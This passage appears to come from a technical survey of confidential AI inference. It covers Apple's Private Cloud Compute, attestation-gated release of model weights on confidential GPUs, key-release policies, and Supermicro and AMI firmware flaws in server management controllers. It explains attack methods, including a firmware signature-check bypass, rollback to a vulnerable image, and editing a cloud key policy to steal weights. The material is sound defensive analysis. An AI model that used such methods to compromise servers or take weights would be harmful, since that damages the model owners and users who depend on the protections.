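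That work is slow, and it matters more now that PCC does more than answer prompts. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) examines Apple Reference Image, a feature that proves a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. PCC has to decrypt the raw image to check it and turn it into a JPEG. The researchers built a small simulation with two servers, one that only processed photographs and one that also secretly kept data of the kind used to train a model. Both passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. The second server kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph, from which the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the small version of the photograph that the server had been given.

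The simulation didn't use Apple's servers, and the paper does not suggest that Apple trains on these photographs. The simulation's result also follows from its set-up, which put both programs on the approved list. In the real system, the second program would have its own entry in the log, and Apple would have to publish it. But the phone still can't tell the two programs apart, so the protection depends on someone finding the extra code.

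Apple pays researchers who find security flaws in PCC, and in 2024 it offered up to $1 million for running code on a server remotely. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw for which Apple paid $150,000. The program that sets up a server during start-up unpacked downloaded files without checking where they would end up. An attacker needed a privileged position on the network and control over the server's configuration. They could then write files with full administrator rights before the server's normal protections had started, and redirect its monitoring data to their own machine.

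The researcher used the virtual research environment to find the flaw. In the published source code, a function that should have checked the configuration was empty. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, gives it a medium severity score and lists no known attacks. Apple fixed it in a later release. Until then, servers with the flaw could have passed every check a phone makes, because they were running exactly the software in the log. The case is good evidence for Apple's openness, which let an outsider find the mistake.

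### Inspecting the servers

An attacker might tamper with a server before it first starts. At the factory, Apple inventories the parts and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects opening. When the server arrives at the data centre, several Apple teams compare data from separate sources to check that it is the same machine in the same state. An observer from outside the company monitors the process. These checks should reveal a chip added to the board, but the images are unlikely to reveal a change inside a chip.

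Apple certifies the server's key only after this. The key depends on a secret built into the server's Secure Enclave. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit of this process, explains that the certificate authority is offline and that people from three separate Apple teams must take part in every signing session. A session may cover thousands of servers. Software runs five checks on each server and confirms that nobody has issued certificates between sessions. Phones won't send anything to a server that lacks a certificate.

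EY audited Apple's controls over how servers enter the system and concluded that they were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit did not cover whether the AI service works as Apple promises. Apple commissions these audits and publishes one every quarter. EY says the public may read the report but may not rely on it.

Some of the servers are in buildings that belong to Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which provide the locks, cameras and access control. EY did not examine these companies' work. Apple reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year.

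### Google's data centres and other changes in 2026

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in servers Apple controlled. In June 2026, Apple announced that its most demanding features, such as agents that use tools, would run in Google's data centres. Besides the Titan chip, the servers there have NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Intel processors that support confidential virtual machines. Apple also built its latest generation of models with the technology behind Google's Gemini. PCC also still runs on Apple's own chips.

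Users of the new servers rely on more companies, but Google can't change the software on its own. Apple's devices accept only releases that Apple has approved, and Apple intends to publish all of them. Apple also doesn't rely on the confidential virtual machine to keep the host out. The host software, which the cloud operator normally keeps private, has to meet the same rules on publication and administrator access. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that Google and Apple have developed an open-source version of it for PCC. The keys that decrypt requests are in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

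Apple can't photograph and seal Google's servers in its own factory process, so it keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in PCC to prevent anyone from adding another unnoticed.

It is too early to say how well this works. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, and promised technical details and research access later in the year. In November, Husain and Nguyen still based their description of the design on Apple's June announcement.

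Apple expanded the front page of its security guide in July 2026, and the contents that ConductAtlas recorded show that PCC now generates images and speech, describes home security videos, and runs agents that can call on several servers. Two entries bear on Apple's original promises. One describes an agent that holds a conversation over a lasting connection and keeps a limited amount of data between requests. In 2024, Apple said that it kept nothing once it had returned a response, which can no longer be literally true of each reply in such a conversation. The other entry describes servers that check each other's attestations on the user's behalf, so the phone doesn't check every server that may see its data.

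Apple's hardware may be changing. iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes pictures of a server with room for up to 32 boards of Apple chips. Apple has not confirmed that the pictures are genuine.

### What users still take on trust

A phone trusts an attestation from one of Apple's own servers because Apple has certified the key that signed it. If Apple certified a key made outside a Secure Enclave, it could attest that a server was running a release in the log while the server ran other software, and it could decrypt every request that reached that server. The log would not reveal this. A back door in the Secure Enclave would have the same effect. The three-team rule makes this difficult for a few dishonest employees, but it doesn't prevent Apple as a company from doing it.

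Apple's signing keys also authorise updates to the phone's operating system, which includes the program that checks attestations and the log, so Apple could weaken that program in an update. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but only for the versions they studied, up to iOS 26.2. They also found that PCC's answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is weak evidence that the servers keep nothing, because a server could store prompts without letting them affect its answers.

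*OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a similar service on ordinary hardware, calls Apple's guarantees questionable because the operator and the root of trust are "essentially the same party". That is fair about the chips, but it gives Apple too little credit for the software, because researchers can download the release that a phone accepted and look for a back door. AWS's customers can't do this with the Nitro hypervisor.

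The objection applies less to the Google servers, because forging evidence about their most sensitive components would require keys from two independent companies. But as Husain and Nguyen note, users now depend on more companies' firmware and supply chains, and a flaw in the processor or the GPU could leak a prompt even if every signature were genuine.

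## Confidential GPU servers that receive model weights only after attestation

Apple decides what software runs on the servers behind Private Cloud Compute, even on those in Google's buildings. An AI developer that rents GPU servers has less control, because the cloud company runs the hypervisor and employs the people who can open the machines. In June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems*, which describes a way to run a model on such servers without letting the cloud company see the model. The weights stay encrypted until a server has proved which software it started. A key-release service then sends the server the key.

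The design involves three parties: the model's owner, the user who sends prompts, and the company that provides the servers. None of them should have to trust the others with its secrets. The design can protect the weights, the prompts or both. A developer could also use it to install a model on a customer's own servers without giving the customer a usable copy of the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the protected area, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. A small program inside the protected area, called the loader, decrypts the weights, puts them on the GPU and passes prompts and answers back and forth. The loader's code contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them, so the other parties can safely read it. The loader also works with many models, so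 its developers rarely have to change it.

### Confidential virtual machines

The loader runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose private memory the processor encrypts so that the hypervisor can't read it. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). In both, the processor creates a temporary encryption key for each virtual machine. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets.

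Encryption alone wouldn't stop a malicious hypervisor from overwriting or rearranging the memory. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory and checks it on every access. With TDX, the hypervisor must send its requests through a small Intel-signed software module.

The processor also measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report with a key that Intel or AMD has certified. Often these contents are only the boot firmware, in which case the measurement doesn't identify the kernel or the loader. TDX has extra registers to which later boot stages can add measurements, much as with a TPM. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so operators usually add a virtual TPM or put the expected hash of the kernel into the measured firmware. The design depends on nobody being able to forge the processor's report, but attackers with physical access have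 sometimes done so.

### How a GPU joins the protected area

A GPU needs the unencrypted weights in its own memory, which the processor's encryption doesn't cover. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the mode works only with TDX or AMD's equivalent. The host assigns the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine. The GPU then blocks the host from its protected memory, switches off a hardware debugging interface and shows the BMC little more than the card's general health.

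The virtual machine first has to check that the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA has published few details of how this works, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed much of it from intercepted messages between the driver and an H100. Each GPU has a secret identity key burnt into its fuses. As the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a separate key for signing reports, so changed firmware would lead to a different signing key.

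A program in the virtual machine requests the report and traces its certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements in the report with reference values that NVIDIA has signed. The virtual machine can then tell the GPU to accept work. NVIDIA supplies the identity, the reference values and the revocation service, so a customer must trust NVIDIA for all three.

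The driver and the GPU also agree on temporary keys to protect the channel between them. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts each piece of data and puts it in an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies it from there, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it. Both sides count the messages so that an attacker can't replay an old one. An interposer on the wires between the processor and the GPU can capture only encrypted data.

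Gu and colleagues found gaps in this channel. The commands are encrypted in transit, but most of the information that describes and orders them is not. A malicious host could follow the GPU's activity and perhaps make it repeat, skip or reorder commands. The time taken by large transfers also revealed their size. These weaknesses expose patterns of activity rather than weights or prompts. However, the researchers couldn't assess the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. They also scanned about four million register locations on the GPU and found that confidential mode hid all but 1,042 from the host. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 do.

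Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. On Hopper servers, up to eight GPUs can join one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these connections out of their design, so a developer that follows the design must secure them separately.

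Blackwell GPUs can also, in principle, access the virtual machine's protected memory directly over an encrypted link, without the bounce buffer. This requires matching support in the processor and in NVIDIA's software. *EnclaveX* reported in June 2026 that NVIDIA did not yet support Intel's and AMD's versions of this feature on its confidential GPUs.

### Anthropic's version for other accelerators

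Some accelerators have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching such a chip to a confidential virtual machine so that nothing else on the server can reach it, but they acknowledge that this isn't fully secure because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a system of this kind that the company was working on. A loader runs in its own virtual machine and appears to the rest of the inference server as a "virtual accelerator". Most of the inference software runs outside that virtual machine, so engineers can change it often without gaining access to the weights. The loader runs a program on the accelerator only if Anthropic's build server has signed it, and the build server signs only code that several engineers have reviewed.

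In Anthropic's version, a TPM measures the loader's start-up and a key service checks the result. Anthropic says it will rely on its cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor until accelerators have better support for encrypted memory. This makes its version weaker than the general design, because it couldn't stop a dishonest cloud provider. It could still stop an intruder who has taken over the inference server, or an Anthropic employee with access to it.

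Prompts are less protected than weights because Anthropic's system also decrypts them on a second server, which turns the text into the tokens the model reads. Anthropic calls that server's security equally important but doesn't describe it.

The differences between chips matter because large AI developers run the same model on several kinds. elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the weights are only as secure as the weakest chip and data centre that holds them. Protecting the weights perfectly on NVIDIA GPUs achieves little if a thief can copy them from another company's accelerator.

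### Releasing the key

On a server with a confidential GPU, the weights reach the loader as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a random data key and puts the result in ordinary cloud storage. A key-release service holds the data key.
2. The cloud provider starts the approved image in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor measures it.
3. The loader creates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves the virtual machine's encrypted memory.
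4. The loader gets a report from the GPU, and a report from the processor that includes the new public key.
5. The loader sends both reports to the key-release service. The host carries the messages but can't read them.
6. The service checks the signatures and certificates, and compares the measurements with its policy.
7. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key with the public key from the processor's report and sends it back.
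8. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU through the encrypted channel.

The signed report has to include the loader's public key because the host can copy any message that passes through it. If the host sends the service a copy of a genuine report, it gets a reply that only the loader can decrypt. If the host replaces the key in the report with its own, the processor's signature no longer matches.

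Only the data key, typically 32 bytes, has to pass through the service, even if the weights take up a terabyte. In a common variation, the data key is encrypted with a second key that never leaves the service, and the owner stores the encrypted data key next to the weights. The loader then sends the encrypted data key along with its reports, and the service decrypts it.

AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message, so a terabyte of model weights must be split into at least 15 messages. Each message needs a different starting value, because repeating one under the same key can expose data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend changing keys regularly and not using one key for too many copies or models.

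A thief who copies the encrypted weights can keep them and decrypt them if someone later leaks the key or finds a weakness in the encryption. Unencrypted copies are a more immediate danger. The owner usually trains a model outside the protected area, so readable weights may remain on the training servers or in a backup, where a thief can take them without attacking the loader. The safest course is to destroy these copies once the encrypted version is ready, but the owner then can't recover the weights if the key is lost.

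NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how to build a system of this kind. The model's owner supplies a virtual machine image and encrypted weights, and the server operator launches the image but never receives the decryption key. Any program that handles readable weights or prompts must be inside the attested area. In NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage containers, a separate service releases the model's key after attestation.

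Developers can rent these servers from Azure, which combines the H100 with AMD's SEV-SNP, or from Google Cloud, which combines it with Intel's TDX. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a private chat service built on Azure's version. Users' devices checked reports from both the processor and the GPU before sending a prompt. The service was meant to remove the need to trust the cloud company, but its virtual machine ran closed-source code from Azure, so users still had to trust Microsoft.

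### Three places for the key-release service

Whoever controls the key-release service decides which software may read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service, in the model owner's account | Easy to set up; may already know how to check attestations | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the account, can bypass or change the policy |
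| A machine that belongs to the model's owner | Control of the cloud account isn't enough to change the policy | The owner has to build a secure service and protect its connection to the servers |
| Inside the confidential virtual machine | The key never leaves the protected area | Just as hard to build, and the key is difficult to preserve through a restart |

The paper gives an example of how the first option can fail. A developer keeps its encrypted weights in Amazon's storage service and the key in Amazon's Key Management Service, under a policy that releases the key only to the approved loader. An attacker takes over an account with administrator rights, perhaps by tricking an employee. The attacker finds the encrypted weights and the name of their key, then edits the policy so that the stolen account may use the key. The Key Management Service then decrypts the weights for the attacker.

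The attacker in this example doesn't have to defeat the processor, the GPU or the loader, because the new policy doesn't require attestation. LiteLLM's two-person rule had a similar weakness, since an attacker could have used the owner's stolen token to switch it off. A developer can reduce the danger by letting as few people as possible edit the policy and requiring a second person to approve each change. This still wouldn't protect the key from the cloud company.

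With the second option, an attacker who takes over the cloud account can still steal the encrypted weights but can't give themselves the key. But the developer has to check attestations correctly, which is difficult. If its service accepted an attestation report without properly verifying the signature, an attacker could replace the loader with a malicious program and still receive the key.

The third option suits the most dangerous models, and RAND's two highest security levels effectively require it. A confidential virtual machine often has no trusted permanent storage, so a key that exists only in its memory is lost when the machine stops. One solution is to keep such a machine running all the time. The developer would presumably want several in different places, so that a power cut couldn't make its weights unreadable.

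Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, wherever the service runs. For especially risky models, the owner can keep the service offline and connect it only when a server has to load the weights. This is practical for a few servers that rarely restart, but much less so for a large fleet where some machine is always restarting.

NVIDIA's plan gives the key-release service to a separate party, which by default doesn't administer the servers. However, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the system doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of that service.

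### Retired images that still pass the check

A key policy can become dangerous if nobody updates it. Suppose version 1 of the loader has a flaw that lets a malicious message take control of it. The developer installs version 2 on all its servers but leaves the measurement of version 1 in the policy. An attacker who controls a host can then start version 1 on a genuine processor and GPU. The hardware's attestation reports are accurate and match the policy, so the service releases the key, and the attacker can exploit the flaw to read the weights.

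Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. It is a form of rollback, and the defence is to remove an image from the policy when it goes out of use. Google's Titan chip makes rollback harder by binding new credentials to new firmware versions, whereas here someone has to remember to update the policy.

While a developer is replacing version 1 across a large fleet, the policy has to accept both versions, or servers still running version 1 can't reload the weights after a restart. An attacker can use the flaw throughout this period. If the flaw is serious, the developer may prefer to remove version 1 from the policy immediately and do without some of its servers for a while.

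The policy also has to reject approved software that is running in an unsafe mode. Some protected environments have a debug mode that lets the host inspect the running program, and a service that releases the key to an environment in this mode has in effect released it to the host. NVIDIA's GPUs have a development mode that leaves encryption on but reopens the performance counters, which can reveal something about what the GPU is computing. A server that holds real weights shouldn't be in development mode, so the service should check for it.

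### GPU drivers and Secure Boot

Many AI servers are ordinary virtual machines without encrypted memory. They can still use Secure Boot to keep out altered bootloaders and kernels, but a Linux kernel running under Secure Boot loads a driver only if it is signed with a trusted key. The operating system's publisher signs the drivers it includes, and NVIDIA's usually isn't one of them. If an administrator installs NVIDIA's driver separately, the kernel won't load it and the GPU won't work.

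The quickest way to use an unsigned GPU driver is to turn Secure Boot off or never turn it on. Secure Boot was off by default on Google's virtual machines in July 2025, according to *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025). The article describes how a customer can sign the driver instead. The customer creates a certificate, starts a temporary virtual machine with Secure Boot off, and installs and signs the driver there. They then make a disk image from this machine and add the certificate to the image's trusted certificates. New virtual machines made from this image can use the GPU with Secure Boot on. Google provides a script that does all this in about half an hour.

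This is a reasonable solution, but it makes the customer responsible for a signing key. An intruder who finds that key can sign a malicious driver, and every machine made from the image will accept it. The customer should therefore keep the private key off the finished image. The temporary machine also needs protection, because malware on it could end up in the image.

A confidential virtual machine has the same problem with drivers, since its kernel also has to check them. Its owner has an additional safeguard if the virtual machine's measurements cover the driver and the key-release service compares those measurements with its policy. NVIDIA's check of the GPU does not cover the driver.

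### The cost in speed

Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations inside the GPU. The extra time goes into encrypting data on its way in and out, and into sending the GPU its commands. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that, on a server with eight B200 GPUs, sending a single command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 in ordinary mode. The paper's test program, which imitated a language model and sent about 181 commands for each step in generating text, took 2.4 times as long per step in confidential mode. When the program bundled all the commands of a step into one, the difference fell to 4%.

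This helps to explain why published slowdowns differ so widely. A small model does little work per command, so a fixed delay for each command slows it more. In Biderman and colleagues' tests on Azure, the smallest model slowed far more than the largest. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) reports a modest slowdown on the H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger one on Google Cloud.

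| Test | GPU | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | Models with 3 and 32 billion parameters | 22% and 0.3% |
| Chrapek | H100 | Language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | A model with 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% and 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

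Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential speed, while the table uses the ordinary-mode speed. Users also waited 22% longer for the first word from Mistral-7B and 28% longer from the Qwen model. The larger Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which may be why its size didn't help. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went. Their test machine had Secure Boot switched off.

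Chrapek found that handling many requests at once reduced the loss, but Biderman and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply from 32 requests upwards. Software probably explains some of the difference. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 35–39% on a single GPU with one popular inference program in its standard form, and less than 1% after correcting the program's settings and code.

A large AI developer that tunes its own software can probably get close to Asad and Grunseid's lower figures. But the two work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service. They also tested only one server, so they didn't measure data transfer between servers, which is harder to do efficiently in confidential mode.

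Attestation also added two to six seconds at the start of each chat in Biderman and colleagues' prototype. *OpenPcc*, the open design that combines reports from an Intel processor and an H100, reduces the delay to a few milliseconds per request by reusing the result for many requests, but the client then relies on a slightly older check.

### Attested software that leaks

The engineer Eric Chiang objects that attesting the hardware doesn't show that the software on it treats data safely. A genuine processor and GPU will protect a program even if it logs every prompt or sends the weights to an outsider. NVIDIA says that its plan doesn't prevent flaws in the inference program or stop applications from logging what users send.

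An attack on NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference, shows that the objection is practical. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that NEAR AI's protected machines ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang had an administrative function for updating weights that could also run code, and NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect it. In early November 2026, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, to reach an administrative function like this one and run malicious code, even though the hardware was working as intended.

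The outside company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed each image of this software since July. In August it pointed out the missing password, but it missed the most important problems, which were that the function could run code and that outsiders could reach it. Because the code was public, reviewers had a real chance to prevent the attack.

Phala, another private inference company, had a simpler problem in the same month. An attacker broke into a server that was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also needed a way in through other Phala systems outside the protected area, including a monitoring dashboard.

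Pattern Labs and Anthropic answer objections like Chiang's by making the trusted program small and letting the other parties inspect it. They recommend leaving out every library the loader doesn't need, since a flaw in any library could expose the weights. A reproducible build lets the other parties confirm that the program on the server matches the code they read. Without one, specialists can compare the finished program with the source code, but this is slower and less certain.

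Close code review is more practical for protecting weights than for protecting prompts. A program that only decrypts weights and passes them to an accelerator can be short enough for a few people to read closely. However, the programs that then run on the accelerator also have access to the weights, so in Anthropic's version the trusted computing base still includes the build server and the engineers who review those programs. A chat service is harder to review this way because far more of its code handles readable prompts, and its developers change it constantly.

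Such careful checking is still rare. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI and Phala, from 2025. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp, and rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem. The reviewers warned that changing a single instruction in one program could create a back door.

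### Companies that use it and companies that plan to

Several companies already run AI models for customers in this way. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). It uses Intel or AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. An Intel service compares the measurements with values Cohere has registered, and the customer's software checks the result before sending a prompt.

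Cohere's *Security Model* promises that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read prompts or answers. It also lists what customers still have to trust, including the chips, Intel's checking service and some closed-source firmware. At launch, Cohere planned to publish all the software that serves the model. The service protects customers' data from Cohere. To protect its weights from a cloud company, a developer would need the same hardware but a different key policy.

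NEAR AI and Phala also run such services, and the company Venice resells access to them. These services mostly run models whose weights anyone can download, so their purpose is to protect prompts. Apple, Google and Meta also have large private AI services, but these differ from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design in their chips and in who controls the keys.

Anthropic has described its system but has not announced that it is in use. In 2025 it said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict what features might result. It was also considering letting other parties run their own key services, so that Anthropic couldn't decide alone which software to trust. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Neither company appears to have confirmed that it releases the weights of its most advanced models only to attested GPU servers.

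## Supermicro and AMI flaws in server management firmware

Secure boot and attestation mostly cover the software on a server's main processor and accelerators. An attacker can also target the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to run the server remotely. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers repeatedly got altered firmware past the signature check on Supermicro's BMCs. AMI supplies BMC firmware to many server manufacturers, and in the same period attackers exploited a flaw in it without needing a password.

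### What control of the BMC gives an attacker

HD Moore, head of the security company runZero, gave the talk *Lights Out* at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He said a single BMC login lets someone use the server's keyboard and screen, switch its power on and off, update its firmware and choose what it starts from. An intruder can then restart the server from their own disk image and install a different operating system. Security software on the main processor can't monitor this because the BMC has its own processor, memory and storage.

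The separate storage also makes an intruder hard to remove. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disks leaves the BMC's flash chip unchanged. Even updating the BMC's firmware may not remove the intruder. iLOBleed, malware that investigators found in HPE's BMCs in 2021, faked the firmware update and stayed in place. It could also wipe the server's disks on command.

It is less clear how easily a BMC can read the server's memory, where an AI server keeps prompts and often a copy of the weights. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* states that BMC firmware has access to all of a server's resources, but Eclypsium sells firmware security products, and Moore's account is more cautious. One older generation of HPE's BMCs can read and write a 16-megabyte window of main memory, which researchers used in 2019 to recover encryption keys from a locked machine. Reaching main memory takes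 more work on Supermicro boards, and the server's settings can block it. Protected memory is a further defence on servers that use confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential mode. On an ordinary AI server, an intruder could simply use the BMC's remote keyboard to type into a session that an administrator has left open. The approved operating system would still be running, and its measurements would not change.

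Access to the BMC can also give an attacker access to the GPUs' own management hardware. NVIDIA's Hopper boards with eight GPUs have a separate management controller, and a notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council describes a flaw that let a BMC administrator become an administrator of that controller. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in a firmware update. NVIDIA's security researchers also found 18 flaws in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits, according to *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

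### How altered firmware passed Supermicro's check

Supermicro's BMCs are meant to accept new firmware only if it has a valid Supermicro signature. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can misuse the BMC until someone changes the password, but the signature check should stop them from installing firmware that keeps them in control afterwards.

A firmware file contains several parts, such as a bootloader, a kernel and a file system, along with a list of where the signed parts are. The BMC joins the listed parts, hashes the result and checks the hash against the signature. This check was flawed because the BMC relied on a list from the file it was checking.

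The toy hash function from the first section, the remainder after division by 97, shows the effect. Suppose a file has three positions, and the BMC always runs the kernel in position 2.

| File | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Positions on the list | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 41 | 58 | Empty | 1 and 2 | H(4158) = 84 |
| Altered | 41 | 59 | 58 | 1 and 3 | H(4158) = 84 |

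The altered file still contains the genuine kernel, and the list directs the check to it. The hash is therefore correct and the signature is valid, but the BMC runs the kernel in position 2. The attacker doesn't need Supermicro's private key or a weakness in the hash function.

Supermicro had included the list among the signed parts, but a file could contain two lists, a genuine one that the BMC hashed and a false one that it followed. Supermicro similarly describes the flaw in its notice as a redirection to a fake table in an unsigned part of the file.

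### Three rounds of fixes

Supermicro disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-10237, in January 2025 and released a fix. The flaw affected several generations of Supermicro boards. An NVIDIA researcher had found it, according to SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack*.

The fix restricted where the listed parts could be and which of them could count as signed. In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025), who works for the firmware security company Binarly, bypassed these restrictions with a file that listed only one part. That part had a permitted name and position and was large enough to hold all the genuine content, which left the bootloader's usual place free for other code. This bypass became CVE-2025-7937.

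Ivanov then examined the X13SEM-F, a board that Supermicro documents as having a root of trust for its BMC. Its update check ran in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's main operating system, but it also relied on the list in the file, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-6198. The root of trust should have caught the altered firmware at the next restart, but it checked only the bootloader. Nothing checked the kernel after that, so Ivanov's altered kernel ran. He confirmed this on a physical board, which is strong evidence that the chain of checks ended too early. The board also accepted older firmware versions, so an attacker could roll the firmware back.

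Supermicro released fixes for both flaws in September 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them. On 16 October, Binarly reported another bypass on the X13SEM-F (*Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*). The new check required the list to be in a fixed position and a signed part to include that position, but covering one byte of the list was enough. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes a similar bypass on an older board, where the September update had also removed the checks Supermicro added in January. The two later bypasses are CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007.

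Supermicro addressed the underlying mistake in January 2026, in its third round of fixes in a year. On the older board, the BMC now requires the list it follows to be the one the signature covers. On the X13SEM-F, the fix restricts the permitted positions so that nobody can move an important part without changing the hash. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that it solves the problem.

Ivanov has two reservations about the result. Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, so the old firmware still has valid signatures. The new code rejects it only because some parts of the old files are in positions that are no longer allowed. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment, so an intruder with full control of that system could bypass them. An intruder might get such control through a flaw like the one Supermicro disclosed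 in June 2026, which on some boards let an administrator run commands on the BMC by entering specially written text in its email settings.

An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC for all of these, which is the main reason the firmware flaws disclosed in September and January have a severity score of only 7.2 out of 10. That score is reasonable for a company whose BMCs only a few trusted employees can reach, but too low for a cloud company that rents out whole servers, because each tenant has full control of a server's main operating system. Moore found that software with that control can often create a BMC administrator account over an internal connection, without knowing any BMC password.

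### AMI's flaw and the missing password

AMI's BMC firmware, MegaRAC, is in millions of devices from many manufacturers, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that could let an attacker get into the firmware over the network without a password. It has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

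Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes a flaw in AMI's version of Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. The firmware could accept requests from the server's main processor without a password. It identified these requests partly by an address in the request, which the sender could set. An outsider could therefore make a request appear to come from the main processor and create an administrator account.

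Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on the HPE Cray XD670, an Asus server and an ASRock Rack device. It tested the Cray firmware on a physical machine and the Asus firmware in an emulator, but only examined the ASRock Rack code. The Cray has the clearest link to AI, since Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025) reports that customers use it for AI and scientific computing. The article also names NVIDIA, Gigabyte and Supermicro as MegaRAC users, though this doesn't show that any particular server of theirs had the flaw.

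An intruder could use the new account to install malicious firmware, restart the server endlessly or raise voltages until components fail. Eclypsium warns that the intruder could send the same commands to every other BMC on the management network. A company training a model on thousands of servers would then have to worry about sabotage as much as theft.

Eclypsium found this flaw while examining AMI's fix for a similar one from 2023, and could not tell whether that fix was incomplete or another change had caused the new flaw.

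On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Eclypsium, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA cites evidence of active exploitation but gives no details of the attacks, and SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* found no public description of them elsewhere. The targets are unknown, and nothing published shows that the attackers took model weights.

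### Waiting for the fix

AMI doesn't send updates directly to the owners of most servers. It gives a fix to the manufacturers, which have to adapt it to their own boards and publish it. The owners then have to install it. The first steps after AMI's fix show how widely the delays varied:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | AMI releases its fix to manufacturers |
| 11 or 20 March | HPE releases an update for the Cray XD670 |
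| 9 April | NetApp still has no fix for some of its storage systems |
| 17 April | Lenovo releases its update |
| 25 April | Gigabyte lists the firmware versions that contain the fix |
| 25 June | CISA reports that attackers are exploiting the flaw |

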